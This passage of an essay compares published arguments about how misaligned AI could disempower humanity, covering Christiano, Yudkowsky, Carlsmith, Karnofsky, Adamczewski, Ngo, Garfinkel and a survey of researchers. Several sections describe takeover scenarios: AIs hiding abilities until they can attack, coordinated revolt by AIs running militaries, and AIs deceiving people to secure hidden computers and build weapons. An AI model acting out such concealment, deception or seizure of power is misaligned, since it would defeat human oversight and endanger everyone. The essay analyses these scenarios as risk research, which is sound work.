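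Gradualism explains why the disaster in the post happens through companies, police forces and armies, but not why Christiano left the details of the final collapse so vague. He gave a separate reason for that: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." This is closer to wanting an argument that doesn't depend on one weapon, and he could have wanted that whatever he thought about takeoff.

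### The 2021 debate with Yudkowsky

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff speeds" almost passage by passage in an online chat, and then argued with Christiano directly. He granted that there is nearly always an earlier and slightly worse version of an invention, but thought people could infer little from this about the invention's effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, he said, there was an almost self-sustaining reactor that produced almost no useful power. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, yet they have far less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world.

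Christiano had already replied to the chimpanzee example in his essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build an economy, so progress on those abilities could be jumpy. Engineers will deliberately make AI as useful as possible, so its usefulness should improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows that a small change to a brain can produce a great deal of new ability, whether or not anyone was aiming for it.

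He had another reason to expect a sudden attack even if abilities improve smoothly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will do nothing suspicious, to avoid being caught, but once it can hide everything, it will attack. A small gain in skill at concealment therefore produces an abrupt change in behaviour, and people who watched only the behaviour would get no warning.

Yudkowsky and Christiano explicitly discussed the connection between takeoff and weapons. In Yudkowsky's picture, the AI that wins a decisive advantage has improved itself extremely quickly and gained nanotechnology. He denied that the best AI of six months earlier would have got 95% of the way to either. Christiano took the opposite view, saying that whatever the world-ending AI does, "there were earlier systems that could do practically the same thing". He thought that if an AI could improve itself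 to overwhelming power in a day, another system years earlier could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to take off.

They also disagreed about where the decisive invention would come from. Christiano expected AI research to attract perhaps trillions of dollars before the end, leaving few large improvements untried. He predicted that coding assistants would improve steadily from nearly useless to very useful, and that AI research would double in speed, then double again in six months, then in three. Yudkowsky thought that world-changing inventions often come from odd prototypes at the edge of a field. He argued that the Wright brothers were first to fly despite all the money spent on transport research, and that everyone in a well-funded field could still overlook the approach that worked.

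Christiano named conditions that would bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view. One was total spending on AI research jumping from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. Another was people refusing to let AI speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then suddenly changing their minds. He thought a hard takeoff was very likely in the second case. As in the 2019 post, his expectations about catastrophe depended on his assumptions about takeoff.

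In the exchange, Christiano called Yudkowsky's models of a sudden threshold "bonkers" and thought it crazy to predict wild events at the end with nothing unusual beforehand. He was objecting to the model of progress and did not mock the nanomachines.

In December 2021, Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, raised the older picture with Christiano, saying that some people think everyone will simply wake up dead one day, and asked what he thought it would look like. Christiano answered that, unless people were very careful, AI systems would by then be running most of the militaries that mattered. Humans would be a small minority, easy to crush if it came to a fight. He thought it more likely that they wouldn't resist much and that the world would "gradually drift off the rails". He compared people to a rich man whose instructions never seem to produce any result and who can't find out whom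 to hold responsible.

He also told Filan that he expected human labour to become obsolete one to five years after AI had doubled human productivity. He guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only a month. A few years would be enough time for armies and companies to come to depend on AI, but a month would not.

### "In more boring ways"

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to "AGI Ruin", Christiano objected to stories in which an AI easily builds nanotechnology and doom follows rapidly from a single failure. He thought this would happen if somebody were "magically given" an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it, but he considered it very unlikely in the real world. He argued that by the time any AI could defeat humanity decisively with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or radically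 advanced human research.

Both branches follow from the 2018 argument. If a weaker AI is hostile and already capable enough, it can win with whatever is available, without waiting for nanotechnology. If weaker AIs are working for people, human science will have advanced a long way by the time nanotechnology becomes possible, and the first AI able to build it will face better-informed and better-equipped opponents. Christiano did not conclude that this second world would be safe, but the people in it would not be taken by surprise as the people in Yudkowsky's story are.

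The argument would fail if AIs concealed their abilities, since a series of systems that all pretended to be mediocre would neither kill anyone nor advance research. Christiano thought this was unlikely because developers constantly train AIs to do things that look impressive, which selects against any system that holds back. So before an AI could develop molecular nanotechnology, another would have visibly done something slightly less impressive.

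This reply to Yudkowsky is plausible but incomplete, because an AI might perform well on everything its developers tested and hide only the abilities they had not thought to test, such as planning a takeover. Christiano described his list of disagreements as "mostly stated without argument". But whether he believed the reply matters more for explaining his stories than whether it is correct. The reply applies the same argument he had been making for four years to a new example.

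Christiano also discussed nanotechnology as a real technology that AI could eventually produce. He criticised Yudkowsky's account of how engineers might train an AI to build it, and suggested that early AIs would manage such projects by learning many smaller tasks and combining them in large collaborations.

### Abrupt coups and boring stories

In the same post, Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that there was a good chance AI systems would take power in an abrupt "coup", leaving people little opportunity to resist. This fits badly with his reputation for describing a slow catastrophe. He added that people consistently reduce this risk to "more boring stories" that suit their existing ideas about the world. He thought letting AIs control killer robots might bring the coup forward, but by less than a year compared with a world in which AI worked only on research.

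Christiano also complained that in discussions of accidents, people turned to risks they considered "more realistic and less sci fi", although these were much less likely to threaten humanity's survival and, he thought, sometimes less plausible. He described strong social and political pressure to spend more time on how AI shifts power in existing conflicts. He suspected that the preference for less science-fictional risks might last until AI systems already posed an existential danger.

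These remarks partly support the ridicule explanation. An influential researcher observed that people in and around his field preferred tame stories, and he thought this preference distorted their judgement. But he did not say that mockery caused the preference. People may describe a coup as something more familiar because they fear sounding foolish, or because familiar things are easier to imagine. He also named no author who had done this, and he did not say that they had left out nanotechnology.

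The remarks are much harder to reconcile with a retreat by Christiano himself. A writer retreating from ridicule would avoid claims that sound like science fiction, but Christiano volunteered that AI might seize power abruptly, that killer robots might help it, and that the world could go from feeling AI's large effects to being unrecognisable within months. Anyone who laughed at nanomachines would probably have laughed at these claims too. A retreat would also mean he still believed in the nanotechnology scenario, but he said plainly that he thought it very unlikely and explained why.

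Christiano may have misdescribed his own opinion, but he published both the 2019 post and the 2022 reply on LessWrong, where readers had known the nanotechnology scenario for years and were among the least likely to mock it. If he had chosen ordinary means to avoid ridicule, he would have had more reason to do so when speaking to outsiders than on LessWrong, where he could have discussed nanomachines freely.

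Christiano predicts that AIs may kill people in boring ways, meaning methods that need no spectacular new invention. He also criticises people for telling boring stories, by which he means stories in which nobody suddenly and permanently loses power. These views are consistent, although the repeated word can make them look inconsistent. A coup by AIs that already run the armies would use boring methods and still involve a sudden, permanent loss of power. Readers of his own 2019 post could make the mistake he complains of if they remember the captured regulators and forget the cascade.

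Christiano returned to this combination of gradual preparation and sudden loss in a February 2023 workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023). He warned at the outset that the talk would be "a little bit on the crazier end". He described the route to catastrophe he considered most likely, though he said there were others. In this scenario, AIs run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most software, make most trades and would fight any war. Only other AIs can follow events quickly enough to notice when an AI misbehaves.

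One rebellious AI is not much of a threat in that world, because the others would stop it or alert people. The danger is that the most capable systems share the same flaw. Each then has reason to rebel only if it expects the rest to join in, and Christiano compared the situation to a human revolt or coup. Obedience can last a long time because every system expects the others to obey. Then a war or another shock makes human control look weaker, a few systems defect, and their defection encourages more. The easier it would be for the AIs to win together, the fewer defections it takes to start a wider revolt.

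Attempts to correct an AI's bad behaviour could make a catastrophe more abrupt. If an AI disables the server it runs on, its developers will penalise it. It may learn to behave well, or it may learn that small acts of disobedience fail and that it should attempt only something too large for people to reverse. Christiano didn't know which it would learn. He put the speculative outcomes in the talk at tens of percent and did not call them very likely. He also expected laboratory experiments to give clear evidence beforehand if the problem was real.

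An audience member asked whether the takeover had to happen everywhere at once, or whether AIs might seize a single country first. Christiano thought small, local failures were possible, but he would be surprised to see AIs take a whole country before the final catastrophe. Earlier in the talk, he had allowed that a single AI might scheme against an otherwise human world, but he thought the more likely danger was a world in which very few people still understood the most important activities.

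## Carlsmith and Karnofsky: arguments that need no particular weapon

Christiano left the final collapse in his 2019 post vague because he thought any precise vision of catastrophe was unlikely to come true. A writer can agree with that whatever he expects of takeoff, and whether or not anyone has ridiculed him. Each disputed claim also gives a doubtful reader another reason to reject the argument that AI could disempower humanity. A writer who wants to persuade that reader therefore has reason to leave out any claim his conclusion doesn't need, including which weapon the AI would use.

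Suppose a hostile AI has four routes to power. Nanomachines have a 10% chance of working, and three more ordinary routes have a 20% chance each. If the four succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8³, or about 54%. A writer who tells only the nanotechnology story is defending something he thinks is 10% likely. If he argues from the other three routes instead, the chance that at least one works is still about 49%. Real routes would not be independent, because good defences would block several at once, but a writer who takes nanomachines seriously may still lose very little by leaving them out.

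### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out the argument for danger as a chain of six premises and gives a probability for each. Carlsmith wrote the report while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He made it public in April 2021 and released it as a paper in June 2022.

Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. He preferred this standard to "superintelligence", though he accepted that it would include some systems too weak to be much of a threat.

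Much of the report is about why such systems might seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but it wouldn't threaten humanity's future. An AI that hacked into more computers to improve its planning, or resisted attempts to take it off the grid, would be much more dangerous. He expects flawed goals to lead to such behaviour because power helps with almost any goal. He describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played simulated hide and seek. The hiders learned to seize blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although the researchers rewarded them only for staying out of sight.

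He also had to explain why anyone would use AIs that might turn on them. He compares such AIs to chimpanzees genetically engineered to be cleverer than humans, which scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food. If the chimpanzees could design a vaccine during a pandemic or win an election for a client, somebody would put them to work, even knowing that the chimpanzees might take power if they saw a chance.

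The table gives Carlsmith's 2021 figures. Each probability is conditional on the premises above it, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all the premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
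| Some deployed systems seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking grows until they have permanently disempowered nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the chain. He put little trust in the result, which ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. A long chain can also lower the total, because a cautious person finds something to doubt in every premise. To check for this, he regrouped the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%.

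Adding a premise that the AIs use nanomachines would have lowered Carlsmith's total. If that premise had a probability of 20%, for example, the total would fall from 5% to 1%. That would be the chance of a catastrophe caused by nanomachines, but Carlsmith was estimating the chance of a catastrophe by any means.

### How much the weapon matters to the total

The method of takeover matters most at the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the disempowerment of nearly everyone. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith saw a very big difference between that and the end of human control. He gave this step a 40% chance. To defend that estimate, he has to believe that some combination of methods would succeed about that often, but he doesn't have to know which one.

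He lists eleven factors that could affect the outcome. They include resources, such as money, computing power, human labour and automated factories, and skills, such as hacking, keeping secrets, influencing public debate and coordinating with other AIs. Under "destructive capacity" he includes biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, drones and robots, new types of advanced weaponry, mass surveillance, and attacks on supplies of food, water and energy. He adds that an AI might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling things people want.

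Nanotechnology is not on the list, although "new types of advanced weaponry" could cover it. Carlsmith comes closest to discussing it in a footnote about grey goo, attached to a contrast between power-seeking AI and nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He notes that grey goo, germs and computer viruses are closer to AI because they copy themselves, but they too lack its agency and intelligence. In Yudkowsky's scenario, self-copying machines give the AI its decisive advantage, whereas Carlsmith compares them with AI and considers AI worse because it could plan against the people trying to stop it.

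Carlsmith calls his examples illustrations and admits that the subject is "science-fiction-y". He includes them partly to make the danger concrete and partly to show how many obstacles an AI could face. Developing new technology can require laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which take time and are hard to hide. An AI that was expensive to train might also need a lot of money to improve itself. It would also face defences that do not exist today, some of them run by AIs still working for people. Yudkowsky's guess of about a week for building molecular machines leaves little time to overcome such obstacles. Carlsmith does not rule out so fast a route, but he warns readers not to assume that every physically possible ability would be available.

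Carlsmith's figures show roughly how much a reader's opinion of nanotechnology should change the total probability. If nanomachines were certain to work, so that the step to disempowerment rose from 40% to 100% and nothing else changed, the total would rise from about 5% to about 13%. If they were impossible and this lowered the step to 30%, the total would fall to about 4%. Proof that nanomachines cannot work would therefore defeat the argument only for a reader who thought AI had no other way to disempower humanity.

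### Takeoff and the charge that the arguments had shifted

Carlsmith separates five things people mean by a dramatic takeoff: AI improves very quickly, it improves much faster than one would expect from past trends, one actor ends up far ahead, AIs speed up the development of AI, or a single system repeatedly improves itself. He thinks any of these could make an important difference, but that serious danger can arise without them. His argument assumes none of them.

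He also doesn't assume that a single AI takes over. No single human rules the world, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future to humans, and people could lose theirs to many competing AIs. Slow progress would not necessarily prevent this. People would probably catch weaker AIs lying or trying to escape, and learn from it. But if developers punish an AI for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect. Even a clear warning may not be enough. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse.

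In a footnote, Carlsmith answers writers, among them Tom Adamczewski in a 2019 paper, who had suggested that the arguments for AI risk had shifted over time. He saw this "in some places", but for him and various people he knew, the basic thrust had been "pretty constant": advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their goals were flawed, they might have reason to disempower humans. Other people sometimes treated a discontinuous or concentrated takeoff as essential to that argument, but he did not. He cites none of his earlier writing to support this account of his thinking, but it fits his report, where he gives the same argument without relying on takeoff.

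Views about takeoff speed explain Carlsmith's case less well than Christiano's. Christiano said that with a fast enough takeoff, his expectations would look more like the old caricature. Carlsmith's argument holds whether takeoff is fast or slow, although the speed affects his numbers. In a slower takeoff, he was less sure that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into disempowerment. In a March 2022 talk for a student group at Harvard, he said that a very rapid takeoff by a single self-improving AI was possible and would be more dangerous, but that the danger was "still very real" for people who didn't believe that story. He had not ruled out a sudden takeoff, so that can't be why he left out nanomachines.

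The purposes Carlsmith states in the report are a better guide. He wanted to answer objections that critics had raised since the early work on AI risk, and to give a complete argument whose premises people could dispute one at a time. One of the critics he cites is Drexler, for his 2019 work on automating tasks with many specialised systems instead of general-purpose agents, not for his work on nanotechnology. Carlsmith also addresses an objection from Scientific American's "Don't Fear the Terminator", that humans seek power because of how they evolved, and that AIs will have a different history. He replies that an AI doesn't need to inherit a human drive, because power would be useful for whatever goals it had. Dismissive critics therefore did influence the report, at least in that he answered their reasons.

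By the time of the Harvard talk, he had become more worried and put his total above 10%. He had raised his figures, especially for the four premises from the incentives to build such systems through the disempowerment of humanity. He didn't give the new figures for those premises, but raising each by a fifth would be enough to double the original total. He also suspected that using so many premises had made his first estimate too low. He did not attribute the change to a new weapon or a new view of takeoff.

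### Karnofsky's population of AIs

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes, in June 2022. He argued that if AIs for some reason joined together to overthrow humanity, they could win. He left the question of their motives to later essays. By defeat he meant that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not that they would subtly mislead people.

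Karnofsky starts with what he calls the standard argument, Bostrom's account of a superintelligent AI whose superpowers include developing weapons that are quick and cheap to build and that no army can resist. He expects this to convince many readers and tells them they can skip the next part. In a footnote, he refers them to a similar argument on the popular blog Wait But Why, particularly its "Nanotechnology blue box".

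He then argues that the danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. Suppose that the first AI able to do roughly what a person can do from a computer arrives around 2036, and is no cleverer than a person. Developers use an enormous amount of computing power to train an AI and much less to run it. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky assumes that training takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power that trained the AI could then run it for

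10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Spread over a single year, that is about 300 million copies working at once. By his comparison, it is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies depends on how much computing power training takes compared with running each copy. If each copy took ten times as much to run and training took no more than before, there would be about 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. Karnofsky says Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies than his figures do. He also expects the population to grow, because the AIs could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

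The weaker part of Karnofsky's argument is how a large number of AIs would defeat humanity. People could try to switch off the computers, so the AIs would need a place where nobody could reach them. He suggests that they might bribe, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing profitable work while using them for something else. From such a "headquarters" they could make money, build robots, break into other computer systems and develop weapons, possibly including biological ones. He describes all this as speculative. His main claim is that a huge population with human skills would find some way to win. He compares it to hundreds of millions of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, which he thinks should worry people.

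Like Carlsmith, he allows for more than one kind of takeover. In his main scenario, AIs already work throughout the economy when they turn on people. He refers readers to Christiano's "What failure looks like", which describes a similar scenario. But he also considers a world in which people hold back and run only a few AIs. He thinks this could be more dangerous in some ways, because a single escaped AI would find plenty of computers to rent and few rivals for them.

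Karnofsky never explains directly why he gives exotic technology so little space. The most obvious explanation is the reason he gives for setting superintelligence aside, that the danger remains without it. He also begins the essay by observing that many people find the idea of AI going to war with humanity "comical and wild", and says he wants to make it feel more serious. He seems to be responding to ridicule, but people found the war itself comical, and he still spends the rest of the essay describing one.

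### Whether they stated their stronger beliefs

One way to tell economy of premises from rhetorical retreat is to check whether the writer has publicly stated the stronger belief elsewhere. A writer who only wants to rely on fewer premises can say that he expects stranger things too, and that his conclusion doesn't need them. Saying so does him little harm and may even help readers who already agree. A writer in rhetorical retreat has to keep quiet, because admitting the belief would invite the mockery he is trying to avoid. The commenter under "AGI Ruin" who wanted writers to at least mention nanotechnology was asking for this kind of openness.

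Karnofsky passes the test. He presents the argument from superintelligence and overwhelming new weapons before his own, treats it as a good argument, and directs readers to a discussion of nanotechnology. He does not say how likely he thinks nanomachines are, but a writer trying to hide them would be unlikely to have included that reference. In a general introduction to his essays on AI, also on Cold Takes and written for readers he had not yet persuaded, he says plainly that the world could end up "run by misaligned AI for ends of its own".

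Carlsmith openly shares most of what he is known to believe. He told his Harvard audience that a sudden takeover by one AI was possible, and he publicly raised his estimate of the risk when he became more worried. The first footnote of his report lists earlier statements of the danger, beginning with Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, in which the AI builds molecular machines. He also thanks Yudkowsky and Soares for comments on earlier drafts. None of this looks like an attempt to distance himself from people whom others found embarrassing.

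The test gives no result for Carlsmith on nanotechnology, because it can only detect a belief that he held back, and he doesn't say in the report or the talk whether he thinks nanomachines are likely. A private remark from 2021 that he considered them the main danger would be evidence of such a belief. Without one, his wish for an argument that didn't depend on a single weapon explains his silence well enough, since he describes how he built the argument and deliberately leaves his list of methods open.

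Passing the test rules out concealment, but ridicule may still have had some influence. Karnofsky gave the older argument a short list and a footnote, and devoted most of the essay to the version that sceptical readers would find easier to accept. He could have done this to rely on fewer premises or to sound less strange. The two motives probably can't be separated in his case, because the premises that needed the most defence were also the ones that sounded strangest.

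### Whether readers can check such an argument

An argument that names no weapon gives critics less to examine. A chemist can ask whether self-copying machines could exist, but has nothing to test if a writer says only that an AI would find a way. If a critic shows that hacking would not be enough, the writer can turn to persuasion, then to robots, and then to weapons nobody has invented. Carlsmith expects real events to involve methods that people are badly placed to foresee. He may well be right, but critics cannot examine unforeseen methods.

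The reply is that the weapon is only one part of the argument, and critics can examine the others. Some of the questions in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which was sent to reviewers of Carlsmith's report, asked for rough probabilities on its claims. According to the instructions, rough numbers are better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". A reviewer who gave the claim about incentives a probability of 20% instead of 80% would get a total a quarter as large, and both sides would know where they disagreed. Carlsmith chose the year 2070 partly so that many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

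The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, mentions several places where someone could challenge the power-seeking argument, including what "disempowerment" means and whether a future without humanity would be a catastrophe. But he disputes a different claim, that power is useful for such a wide range of goals that AIs will tend to seek it. If he is right, the argument is seriously weakened whatever weapons an AI might have, and he can make his case without knowing any chemistry. Readers can also check Karnofsky's population estimate without knowing chemistry, by changing the two costs and repeating the division.

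This answers the objection for most of Carlsmith's chain, but not for the step to disempowerment. He describes eleven factors and the obstacles to each, then gives a figure of 40% without showing how he derived it from them. A reader whose own estimate is 10% can't tell which factor they have underrated. Karnofsky's claim that a large population of AIs would probably find some way to avoid shutdown has the same problem. A detailed story would help here, even if it was unlikely to come true, because the writer would have to say who keeps the power stations running and how long the robots take to build.

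The means available to an AI also affect whether it would try to take over. Carlsmith points out in the report that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power people seek depends on how easily they can get it, and the same should be true of an AI. If it had a weapon that was fast and almost certain to work, even a slight preference for being in charge might be reason enough to use it. If its best plan relied on bribed humans and hijacked drones, and would probably get it shut down, it might do better to keep working for people.

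Carlsmith later acknowledged part of this problem. In an essay on power-seeking, he wrote that general arguments for AI risk seldom look closely at an AI's motives, or at the trade-offs facing one that is powerful but not all-powerful. He thought his 2021 report shared this fault to some extent, and that he had done better in a later report on scheming, where AIs pretend to be well behaved to gain power. One reader replied that people had long made this criticism of the 2021 report. Carlsmith still gives the usefulness of power as the main reason to expect AIs to seek it, but he revised his account of how an AI would decide whether to seek power. That decision depends partly on the methods he had left open.

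## Whether the dates favour either explanation

The ridicule explanation requires mockery to have come before the new stories, and the takeoff explanation requires writing about gradual change to have come before them. The table lists the main accounts published before 2023 alongside the mockery and embarrassment of the time.

| Date | Account | How the author treats the weapon | Mockery or embarrassment |
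|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2006 | Yudkowsky's draft chapter (2006) | Includes a general argument from intelligence | Drexler regrets the name "grey goo" (2004) |
| 2014 | Christiano's early essays | No weapon; machines' decisions gradually shape the future | |
| February 2018 | Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" | No catastrophe story; weaker AIs change the world first | |
| March 2019 | Christiano's "What failure looks like" | Companies, police forces and armies that depend on AI | |
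| April 2021 | Carlsmith's report | An open list of methods | "Don't Fear the Terminator" is already out, and Carlsmith answers it |
| June 2022 | Karnofsky's essay and Christiano's reply to "AGI Ruin" | Hacking, money and robots; "more boring ways" | Readers of "AGI Ruin" warn that talk of nanotechnology puts people off |
| 2023 | | | A SneerClub member mocks a "nano-robotic virus" |

The mockery of 2023 can't have caused anything that Christiano, Carlsmith or Karnofsky published between 2018 and 2022. The warnings under "AGI Ruin" also came too late to influence Christiano's 2019 stories or Carlsmith's report. The nanotechnology story was still circulating when the newer ones appeared. Yudkowsky published his best-known version of it in June 2022, the same month as Karnofsky's essay.

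### Adamczewski's account of the shift

People in the field had noticed a change in its arguments well before 2023. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) described one on 25 May 2019, about two months after Christiano published his catastrophe stories. Adamczewski had done the work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

Adamczewski started from an argument he found in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that an existential catastrophe is likely because the alignment problem makes AI dangerous and AI capabilities will probably jump discontinuously. He thought Bostrom needed the jump to explain how a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, why people couldn't solve alignment by trial and error, and why a "treacherous turn" is likely. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Rohin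 Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a summary of Adamczewski's paper that without a jump, people would presumably see weaker AIs try to deceive them and fail.

Adamczewski then described writers who had given up part of this argument. Christiano and Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem. They argued that if companies deploy advanced AIs throughout the economy before anyone has solved alignment, human values will eventually lose their influence over the future. Adamczewski thought they took no clear position on the third feature, whether this outcome counted as an "existential risk". Other writers dropped the alignment problem as well. They worried that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would wear away human values. Adamczewski thought these risks were rarely existential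 in scale.

In his summary, Shah explained why Christiano and Grace didn't need the jump. A gradual loss of human influence only requires AIs in general to be more capable than humans, whereas a decisive strategic advantage requires one AI to be far more capable than every other AI. Shah also raised the objection that people could correct misaligned AIs while they were still weak. He wasn't satisfied with it, because an early AI might be hard to fix but behave well enough to be useful, so people would keep using it.

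Nanotechnology isn't one of Adamczewski's three features. The shift he described was mainly in what writers expected of takeoff and whether they blamed misalignment, and it had already happened by May 2019. This fits the gradualism explanation better than the ridicule one. But it isn't direct evidence about weapons, because a writer could stop expecting a sudden jump and still think nanomachines likely.

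Adamczewski also complained that writers had generally made the newer arguments in less detail, and that he couldn't always tell which argument motivated the people working on AI. He asked advocates to say which arguments were crucial for whom. He thought this would help people judge the case for putting AI ahead of other causes, choose what to work on, and avoid misunderstandings with sceptics and sympathetic outsiders. An advocate who answered honestly could not also be in rhetorical retreat. Carlsmith's 2021 footnote about the shift is a partial answer.

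One reader suggested that the field had changed whom it counted as members. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main risk was bad people using AI, but the field didn't yet include them. The same reader noted that some early concerns, such as whether an AI's values would stay the same as it rewrote itself, had nothing to do with sudden growth. Another reader thought many people who worked on AI because of a possible jump gave it a probability below 50%. They could say a gradual catastrophe was most likely and still choose their work with a sudden one in mind, without hiding anything.

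### Ngo and Garfinkel

Richard Ngo had noticed the variety four months earlier, after a conference on AI. He had thought that people were describing different sides of one idea, but in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (Ngo, 2019) he counted at least six arguments, and a person could accept any one of them while rejecting the rest. In the first, which he credited to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, an AI pursuing a badly specified goal rapidly seizes control. In another, from a blog post by Christiano, AIs come to dominate the economy, and their decisions eventually become too complex for people to correct. Ngo wrote this in January 2019, so readers already associated Christiano with a catastrophe that happens through the economy before Christiano published "What failure looks like".

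Ngo's list does include new weapons, but under misuse. He thought an AI that surpassed humans at science could invent very destructive weapons much faster than people can, and that malicious or irrational people might use them.

Ngo found the number of arguments slightly suspicious. If a field keeps its conclusion while the reasons for it change, he wrote, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition", meaning that people may be looking for reasons to believe what they already want to believe. He countered this with a comparison he credited to Beth Barnes. Members of an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might have disagreed about whether to fear deliberate use, accidental detonation, a far larger chain reaction than expected, or political instability, and still been right to worry. Ngo's warning applies best to someone who replaces one reason with another and never reconsiders the conclusion,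 but at the conference he had met different people with different reasons.

Ben Garfinkel, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, was more worried about the quality of the newer arguments. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said many of them consisted of a couple of blog posts from the past year. Bostrom had spent more than a hundred pages on a single version of the danger. Garfinkel found some of the newer arguments plausible, but he wouldn't have felt comfortable urging people to spend millions of dollars or change careers because of them. The interview came out in July 2020, but Lempel had recorded it about a year earlier, so the posts dated from roughly 2018 and 2019.

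In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question session held after the interview came out, Garfinkel said he was confident that average views in the effective altruism movement had shifted over the previous three years. People had become less likely to expect discontinuous progress or the very early arrival of powerful AI, and their worries had become more varied. He thought Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" had been influential. But he didn't think new evidence could fully explain the change, because he saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written the essay in the mid-2000s.

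Someone who had known the same people replied that most of those he could think of still held roughly the views they had held in 2017. He thought the main change was the arrival of younger researchers, who tended to agree with Christiano more than with Yudkowsky's institute. Christiano himself might simply have been explaining his long-standing concerns more publicly. The commenter also remembered a lot of talk in the summer of 2017, some of it from staff at leading organisations, that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". If he remembered correctly, the shift was under way more than six months before "Takeoff speeds".

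Shah's experience was closer to Garfinkel's. The commenter had first explained the newcomers' views by saying that many of them had trained in machine learning. Shah corrected this, saying that he, Christiano and another researcher whom the commenter had in mind had come from other parts of computer science. He suspected that they had all moved into machine learning because they disagreed with the institute's approach. If he was right, their disagreement came before their work in machine learning.

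### The survey of risk scenarios

These recollections conflict, and each comes from someone who knew only part of the field. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett gathered broader evidence in August 2020 and published some of the results in 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked what kind of catastrophe AI would cause, whereas earlier surveys of hundreds of AI experts had covered how likely one was, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

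Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then give a probability for each of these scenarios:

- **"Superintelligence".** A single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **The second part of "What failure looks like".** Many AIs seek influence, and people permanently lose control when the AIs fail catastrophically.
- **The first part of "What failure looks like".** AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
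- **War.** AI contributes to a human war that causes the catastrophe.
- **Misuse.** Someone causes the catastrophe by deliberately misusing AI.

The median probability for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The first three scenarios, in which misaligned AIs take control, had a median combined probability of 50%. Respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while a quarter of respondents gave "Superintelligence" 5% or less. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

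Of the survey's respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This is the most useful result for dating the shift, and it counts against the commenter's view that hardly anyone had changed their mind. It is also harder to attribute to ridicule than a change in published stories would be, because respondents answered a questionnaire and the researchers published only combined results.

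However, Carlier and his colleagues warned that respondents might have lowered the estimate without becoming more doubtful about a fast takeoff. Suppose a researcher gives a sudden takeover by one AI a 5% chance and all other AI catastrophes together a 1% chance. The takeover then makes up about 83% of the total risk. A few years later, after reading about war, misuse and gradual loss of control, she raises the others to 5%. The takeover now makes up only half of the total, although she still gives it a 5% chance. This could have happened to many respondents, since Carlier and his colleagues thought nearly all the other scenarios had come to people's attention only in the previous four years or so.

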